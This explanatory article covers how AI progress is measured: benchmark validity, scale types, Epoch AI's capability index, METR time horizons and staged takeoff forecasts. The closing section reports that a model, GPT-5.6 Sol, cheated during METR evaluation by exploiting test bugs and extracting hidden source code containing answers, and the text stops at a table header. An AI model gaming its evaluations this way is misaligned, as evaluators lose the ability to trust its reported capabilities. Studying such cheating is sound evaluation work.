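# Single capability scales and staged takeoff accounts of AI progress: how they are built and whether they are valid

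## What it means to measure AI progress on one scale or in stages

People who follow artificial intelligence usually describe its progress in one of two ways. One is to plot each system's score on a capability scale, a single number meant to measure overall ability, against its release date. The other is to describe stages in which AI takes over some human work, then most of it, then AI research, and finally far exceeds human ability. This requires a level scheme, a list of named stages with a criterion for each. Both methods depend on test results and on assumptions about what those results mean.

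### Benchmarks, latent variables and construct validity

Most of the tests are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the task and the scoring rule from the phenomenon they are meant to measure. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the stored solution.

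Suppose 100 language models each answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The result is a grid of 100,000 ones and zeros, which can be turned into percentages and a ranking. In *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, Truong and Koyejo (2025) ask whether this has measured anything yet. They compare it with reading a mercury thermometer. The height of the column is only a reading, and people trust it as a temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. People often lack that kind of understanding of AI evaluation scores.

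Overall capability is a latent variable, which researchers infer from test scores because they cannot observe it directly. The inference starts from the fact that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as we would expect if a single ability underlay their scores. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likens its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model fitted from many benchmarks, to an IQ test. But the pattern doesn't prove that such an ability exists. Truong and Koyejo describe network models, in which test items influence one another directly without a common cause, and note that researchers often cannot tell from data which account is right.

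Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its makers say it measures. The concept comes from psychological testing, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. BBQ, a benchmark developers use to test for social bias, illustrates how validity can fail. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the question cannot be answered. A model that picks John may be applying a stereotype, or it may just reason badly.

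Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this against data from 53 models and 56 benchmarks. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). So when a developer reports a better BBQ accuracy score, the gain may partly reflect better reasoning.

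Averaging more benchmarks cancels errors that vary from test to test, but not errors that the tests share. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings more strongly than a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). An average over many tests in one format will partly reflect how well models handle that format.

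Evidence of validity is often missing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presented any, and that only about 41% of the benchmarks rested on a widely agreed definition of what they were testing. A test can measure the right thing even if nobody has shown that it does, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it takes such findings to mean that many benchmarks are largely useless. Truong and Koyejo adopt a definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom that separates validity from the evidence for it. Under this definition, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the results. This is a demanding standard for a capability scale, because if AI systems have separate abilities and no general one, no test can validly measure general capability.

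### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI is "climbing steadily towards superhuman ability" may be making three different claims:

- **Common order:** systems keep the same order across tasks, so that a system which beats another on one task beats it on all of them.
- **Equal steps:** equal distances on the scale are equal gains in capability.
- **Fixed stages:** progress passes named stages in a fixed order.

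The claims are easy to confuse because a single rising line suggests all of them. A small table of invented scores is enough to show how they differ.

| Percentage correct | Algebra | Translation | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| System B | 55 | 30 | 60 |
| System C | 80 | 70 | 90 |

C beats B and B beats A on every task, so the systems have a common order. But the table doesn't establish how far apart they are on a single scale, because the relative sizes of the gaps vary by task. On algebra, the gap between A and B (35 points) is larger than the gap between B and C (25 points). On translation, the gap between A and B is half as large as the gap between B and C (20 points against 40), and on coding the two gaps are equal.

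Fixed stages can fail here too. Suppose a level scheme makes algebra the first stage, translation the second and coding the third, with a pass mark of 50%. System B has passed algebra and coding but failed translation, so it has met the criterion for the last stage without meeting the one before. C scores higher than B on every task, so it will pass whatever B passes. When systems have a common order like this, passes accumulate in some sequence as systems get stronger, but it may not be the sequence the scheme sets out.

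The other claims can also hold alone. The total time a courier takes to make a day's deliveries, some in town and some in the country, is measured in equal steps, yet one courier may be faster in town and another on country roads. Pupils go through the school years in a fixed order, but two pupils in the same year may be strong in different subjects, and each year need not add the same amount of learning.

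### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theory has exact terms for what a set of numbers can represent. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

An ordinal scale shows only the order of the things it ranks. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not represent the same difference in hardness as the step from 9 to 10. Squaring every number would produce an equally good scale, because the order would stay the same.

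On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. In Celsius, for example, going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 70 to 80. Multiplying all the values by a positive constant and adding another constant preserves this property, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit (°F = 9/5 × °C + 32). Squaring the values would destroy it, because equal steps would become unequal.

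A ratio scale also has a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on a scale that has one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, they are 333.15 and 303.15, so the hotter object's temperature is about 10% higher.

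The same number can belong to different types of scale depending on what it stands for. A benchmark score is a ratio scale when it counts correct answers, since 40 is twice as many as 20, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of mathematical ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizon has a true zero in minutes, but twice the minutes need not be twice the capability. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump on its index should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, which is a claim that the index is an interval scale. It also calls the absolute values meaningless, so a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 50% more capable than one at 100. The numbers in a level scheme are ordinal at best.

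Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal. He considered averages on such scales strictly improper but thought they often led to useful results. He warned that these averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

### What an order reversal refutes

An order reversal occurs when one system beats another on one task but loses to it on a different task. Swapping the translation scores of B and C in the earlier table produces one.

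| Percentage correct | Algebra | Translation | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| System B | 55 | 70 | 60 |
| System C | 80 | 30 | 90 |

No single order fits these scores. Suppose each system has one capability number, c, and its score on each task t is f_t(c), where f_t can be any curve that rises as c rises. C's lead in algebra then requires C to have a larger c than B, but B's lead in translation requires the opposite. Changing the steepness or shape of the curves cannot remove this contradiction as long as they all rise.

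The reversal therefore refutes a strict common order, but not an average tendency. Comparing the three systems in pairs on each task gives nine comparisons, and eight still agree with the order A, B, C. The mean scores are 20, 61.7 and 66.7, so C still ranks first, but its lead over B now depends on how the tasks are weighted. B overtakes C if translation counts for more than about 41% of the total and the rest is split evenly between algebra and coding. In the earlier table, no choice of positive weights could change the ranking.

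Rank correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the table with the reversal, the average across pairs of tasks is 0.67. Epoch AI found an average of 0.73 among a set of real benchmarks, but cautioned that the estimates rest on relatively few observations. An average of 0.73 is well below the 1 that a strict common order would give, though measurement error alone would lower the figure somewhat. It is still high enough that a model's rank on one benchmark is a real help in predicting its rank on another.

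Published scores for two models of September 2026 appear to rank them in opposite orders on two benchmarks. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the software company Vellum lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, citing OpenAI's table. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds its model's score to 98%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the software company MindStudio lists Astra at about 57.2% and Fable 5.1 at 65% with tools allowed. Vellum's and MindStudio's figures are second-hand, and differences in tools or settings could explain part of either gap.

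Chance can also produce a reversal when two systems have similar scores, so a convincing case needs gaps larger than the measurement error. Readers often can't check this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

### Takeoff, and the decisions that rest on these scales

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, often through AI doing AI research. In a staged takeoff scenario, such as the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, takeoff passes through named milestones, each of which speeds up progress toward the next.

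That last clause adds a causal claim to the claim of fixed stages. Milestones could arrive in the predicted order without any of them speeding up the next, much as children lose their milk teeth in a fairly regular order without one loss causing the next. A scenario of this kind therefore needs separate evidence that each milestone speeds up the next, in addition to evidence for the order.

Desai and colleagues note that benchmark scores shape adoption decisions, regulatory assessments and public narratives about AI progress. Different decisions depend on different claims about the scores. A forecaster who extends a trend line, or who reads a steeper slope as faster progress, needs equal differences in score to represent equal differences in capability. An ordinal scale doesn't guarantee this. Three successive models that score 1, 2 and 3 on an ordinal scale seem to show steady progress.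 Squaring the scores preserves their order, so an ordinal scale permits it, but the same models then score 1, 4 and 9 and progress seems to accelerate.

A safety threshold is a level of some dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The scale used to set it does not need equal steps, because it only has to show whether a system has reached the threshold. An overall score can safely replace a direct test of the dangerous capability only if the score and the capability rise together closely enough. A regulator who treats an early stage as advance warning of a later one is also assuming that the stages come in a fixed order, and will get no warning if the later ability comes first.

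A company choosing a model to buy mostly needs a correct ranking of models on its own tasks. OpenAI describes Astra as state of the art in professional work. MindStudio reports that Astra lost ground on a test of tool use in banking, and that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis found its total cost per task was around 75% higher than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A bank that chose by overall rank could pay more for a model that does the bank's work less well.

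## How benchmark scores are combined into one number

The simplest way to combine benchmark scores is to average them, but averages are only comparable if every model has taken the same tests, and usually they haven't. Once strong models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers move on to harder ones, on which older models would score about 0%. The table below shows this with some of the scores Epoch AI has plotted against its index for three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of mock papers for the AIME competition, and the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

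| Model | Index value | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 112.0 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 134.7 | – | 45% | 5% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

Mistral 7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but other models connect them. GPT-4 was tested on both GSM8K and AIME, and GPT-4.1 mini on both AIME and FrontierMath. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses overlaps like these to put models and benchmarks on a single scale, and the ECI applies its method. Google DeepMind, whose models appear on the scale, funded the paper and supplied some of its authors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI is an independent product.

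### The formula

The method predicts every score from three numbers:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. It is used here as the link function, which converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. The formula comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test difficulty together. Examiners use these models to compare students who took different tests.

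On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, because σ(0) = 0.5. A model 2 units above the benchmark should score σ(2), or 88%, and a model 1 unit below it should score σ(−1), or 27%. A score on this benchmark can also be converted back into the gap between capability and difficulty, which equals ln(score/(1 − score)). A model that scores 88% is therefore estimated to be 2 units above the benchmark.

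This is enough to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model X scores 88% on benchmark P and 27% on benchmark Q, both with a slope of 1. X is 2 units above P and 1 unit below Q, so Q is 3 units harder than P. Model Y has taken only Q, where it scored 50%. That puts it level with Q and 1 unit above X. The formula then predicts that Y would score σ(3), or 95%, on P.

The slope measures discrimination, or how sharply a benchmark separates weaker from stronger systems. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Between index values of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. To go from 20% to 80%, a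 model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at telling similar models apart near that difficulty, but WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

Every benchmark becomes uninformative near the ends of its curve. With a slope of 1, an increase in score from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of capability, while an increase from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.7 units. On a test of 100 questions, a single marking error could therefore change a very strong model's estimated capability by a large amount.

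### Fitting the numbers and fixing the scale

A computer has to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores, because none of them is known in advance. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete grid. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the scale depends on overlap between tests. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which used consistent settings, and the rest came from outside sources, where settings varied.

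The fit starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then uses least squares to adjust them, minimising the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted scores. Ho and colleagues also used L² regularisation with a strength of 0.1, which discourages extreme values by adding a penalty that grows with the square of each estimate. Without a penalty like this, a benchmark on which every model scored 0% would fit best with an infinite difficulty.

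The scores alone cannot determine where the capability scale's zero lies or how large its unit is, because infinitely many scales fit them equally well. For example, a slope of 1, a capability of 3 and a difficulty of 1 give 1 × (3 − 1) = 2, which the logistic function converts to a predicted score of 88%. Adding 10 to both the capability and the difficulty leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the prediction stays the same. Doubling both and halving the slope also gives the same prediction, since 0.5 × (6 − 2) is still 2.

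Ho and colleagues fixed the scale using one benchmark, WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning. They set its difficulty to 0, which fixes the zero, and its slope to 1, which fixes the unit. The freezing and boiling points of water fix the zero and unit of the Celsius scale in a similar way. The choice of WinoGrande was arbitrary, but the estimates changed very little when Ho and colleagues used other benchmarks instead.

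### How well one number predicts the scores

If every benchmark has a positive slope, the formula predicts that all benchmarks rank the models in the same order. When two benchmarks rank models differently, some of the predicted scores must be wrong. The size of these errors shows how much a single number leaves out.

Ho and colleagues measured the errors with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect prediction. The average R² within a single benchmark was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. One number per model therefore explains most of the differences between models on well-covered benchmarks, though the same scores were used to estimate the capabilities. Cross-validation is a harder test because the predicted scores are left out of the fit. It gave an R² of 0.86 across all benchmarks together,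 with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This R² is higher partly because the pooled scores include large differences between easy and hard benchmarks, which are easier to predict than differences between models on the same benchmark.

Some of the errors follow a pattern that random noise would not explain. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different abilities, and Epoch AI has nicknamed the Claude models' mix of strengths and weaknesses "Claudiness".

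Small specialised models can also depart from the common order. In the GSM8K data that Epoch AI plotted, the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B had an index value of 84.5 and scored 35%, while LLaMA-13B had a higher index value of 100.6 but scored only 21%. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get a low index value despite being very capable in their own field.

### What the fit inherits from its data

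Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used one overall score per benchmark because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. This let them include more benchmarks and go further back in time, but it discards information. The fit cannot distinguish two models that each score 50% on a benchmark, even if one solved the first half of the questions and the other solved the second half.

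It also makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has about 16,000 questions but contributes only one score per model. Splitting it into two halves of similar difficulty would give it two scores per model and about twice the weight in the fit, even though no model's answers would have changed. A subject with many benchmarks gets more weight in the same way. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

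To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, they refitted the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The estimated yearly improvement of the leading AI models had a median of 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that no single benchmark has much influence on the estimate. But the full set leans towards mathematics, as will most random selections from it, so the test gives little indication of how a different mix of subjects would change the result.

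Another worry is that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published set, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's rate. But random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps just as large, so the data do not establish that tuning caused the gap.

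The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overstates how hard these benchmarks are.

### From capability units to working time

The paper estimates GPT-5's capability at 2.65, which is hard to interpret in practical terms. One option is to compare it with a familiar improvement, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4 is at 1.60, so that jump is 1.05 units, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between the two.

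Ho and colleagues also converted capability into time horizon, which is measured in human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already measured time horizons for some of the models. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of these models to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of time horizon, and kept the rest to check it. The R² was 0.85, and the resulting formula is:

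time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 is about 5.2, and exp(5.2) is about 181, so its estimated time horizon is about three hours if the unit is minutes. GPT-4's is a little under four minutes. The paper does not print a unit next to the formula, but minutes are the only unit that comes close to matching its forecast, which projects a capability of around 4.4 by October 2028 and converts this to a time horizon of 17 weeks. At 4.4 the formula gives about 115,000, which is 11 weeks in minutes, nearly 700 weeks in hours and just over a day in seconds.

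The gap between 11 and 17 weeks is probably due to rounding, because small changes in capability have large effects on the time horizon. An extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40, and an extra 0.1 units multiplies it by about 1.45, so a capability of 4.5 already gives almost 17 weeks. These are weeks of 168 hours, so 17 of them equal about 71 working weeks of 40 hours.

At 0.55 units a year, the formula implies that time horizons grow about 7.6-fold each year, doubling roughly every four months. The paper's main text gives the doubling time as five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four.

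The capability score predicts time horizon better than most single benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, predicted time horizon with an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get from so few. Still, the formula describes a correlation among models that existed in 2025, and the forecast applies it far beyond their range. Ho and colleagues call this way of interpreting the scores "fairly speculative".

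### The current index

Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index but kept the formula. It says it now uses Bayesian modelling, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so that noisier benchmarks have less influence. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative.

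The fit now fixes the scale by requiring the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1, rather than by using WinoGrande. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. In the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so 0.84 of the paper's units correspond to 20 index points. OpenAI's o3 was at 2.51, which is 0.70 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and converts to an index value of 146.7. Its index value was 147.1 in September 2026, after Epoch AI had added many more models.

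The table gives selected values from the data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
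| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest value, but its interval overlaps almost completely with those of the other three models from 2026. The index clearly shows that all four are ahead of GPT-5, but not which is the most capable. The data are too old to include GPT-6 Astra or the model that Anthropic presents in *Claude Fable 5.2*.

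OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the highest value has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. The original paper's rate of 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points, which roughly agrees with the newer data. Extending the trend line to 8 October 2026 gives 166.7, and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new leading model at that date is 163.2 to 172.4.

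A model's value can change even when nobody tests it again, because each new score affects the estimated difficulties and slopes. For example, o3-pro's value was 148.8 in an earlier edition of the data, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and 147.5 in September 2026. Anyone comparing two models should take both values from the same edition.

### Indices that average chosen benchmarks

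Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of each model's results on a set of benchmarks the firm chooses. It does not require a general capability to exist. It summarises performance on those tests, much as a consumer price index summarises the cost of a chosen basket of goods. The ECI, by contrast, estimates a latent variable and predicts scores from it, so data can show where it goes wrong, as they did for SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench. An average makes no such predictions, and its usefulness depends on whether its tests and weights suit the reader's purpose.

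In an equally weighted average, a rise from 50% to 60% on one benchmark counts the same as a rise from 88% to 98% on another. In the ECI's formula, with a slope of 1, the first rise corresponds to 0.4 units of capability and the second to 1.9. Missing results are also a bigger problem for an average than for the ECI. A model that scores 95% on an easy test and 15% on a hard one averages 55%, while a model that scores 90% on the easy test and never takes the hard one averages 90%. The publisher of an average therefore has to run every test on every model or find a way to fill the gaps.

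Some people average the indices themselves. *LLM Benchmark Results*, a personal web page that compares language models, has a composite that gives equal weight to Artificial Analysis's index and one from Vals AI, another evaluation company. A second composite includes the ECI, with a weight that starts at 30% and shrinks as the uncertainty about a model grows. If the 90% interval for a model is 6 points wide and the models on the page span 30 points, the weight is 30% × (1 − 6/30), or 24%. Averaging indices can also hide double counting, because a benchmark that appears in two of them counts twice, just as MMLU would in the ECI if MMLU's makers split it in half.

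## How task length is used as a scale

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it, whereas difficulty in the ECI is estimated from models' scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and getting a program for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

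METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. Their attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. The last step fits a curve to the results:

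P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and σ is the logistic function from the ECI's formula, so predicted success is 50% when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly predicted success falls as tasks get longer. Each model has its own slope, whereas the ECI has one for each benchmark.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining short tasks does not make a long one, so METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

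### The 50% and 80% horizons

The table shows the success rates that the formula predicts for two invented models, P and Q. Both have a 50% horizon of one hour, but P has a slope of 0.6 and Q has a slope of 1.2.

| Task length | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 8% |

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. For P, 1.39/0.6 is 2.3, so halving one hour 2.3 times gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The same calculation gives 27 minutes for Q. P's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, while Q's is almost half.

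The choice of success rate can also change which model ranks higher. If P's 50% horizon rose to 90 minutes and its slope stayed the same, P would rank above Q at 50% but below it at 80%, where P's horizon would be 18 minutes and Q's would be 27.

Real models have mostly resembled P. Their average slope on METR's tasks was roughly 0.6, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The two horizons grew at almost the same rate between 2019 and 2025, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%.

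Even the 80% horizon is too generous for work that requires fewer than one failure in five. On P's curve, the 99% horizon is 18 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. If the scoring were faulty on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

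The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. On average this holds well for METR's tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates.

Task length predicts a model's success on a single task much less well. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon falls within that range, but its chance of success on most of those tasks was far from 50%.

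The time a task takes humans also predicts its difficulty for AI better at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with length. Within that range, a small improvement in a model can therefore greatly lengthen its time horizon, so equal multiples of time may not be equal gains.

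The result also depends on whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to solve a small set of real problems in METR's code. AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted and was worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, so METR advises readers to think of a new hire or a freelancer when they interpret a time horizon.

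Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR's task lengths leave out the time spent on failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

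The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that varies with difficulty can distort it. Such an error probably affected Kwa and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators guessed the task lengths. The annotators underestimated the lengths of the easiest tasks in particular, which lowered the horizons of weaker models and made progress look faster. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar bias in METR's data, where more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks.

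### Horizons in other domains

Giving each model a single horizon also assumes that the same curve fits all kinds of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested this by estimating horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Where only an overall percentage was public, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and estimated the horizon that would produce that percentage. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

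Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and software work ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a web browser or desktop computer. These shorter horizons were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind the others.

The time horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR measured it by taking the distance Tesla's system covered between disengagements, when the driver takes over, and converting it to driving time. Tesla may be a poor guide to the best self-driving systems, since METR thinks Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains, but the rates differed by a factor of about seven between Tesla and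 a set of mock AIME exams.

A short task can be hard for AI for reasons unrelated to its length. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, people succeed about 73% of the time and take a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems scored a little over 40% when Epoch AI compared them with people. The earlier OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures examined. Conversely, Epoch AI points out that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

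For some tasks, length is almost unrelated to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, because video length has so little effect on accuracy. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison, so the growth rates it found apply only where task length works as a measure of difficulty. The benchmarks behind those rates also leave out most of the economy. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

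### The ceiling of the task suite

Estimating a model's 50% horizon requires both tasks it passes and tasks it fails. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond them and its estimate is an extrapolation.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

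Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for models METR had already measured. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

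In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring beyond that reliably would require longer tasks, and timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the human attempts in the original study combined.

### How cheating changes the reading

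METR (2026) encountered a different problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model's horizon depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, either by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

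| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
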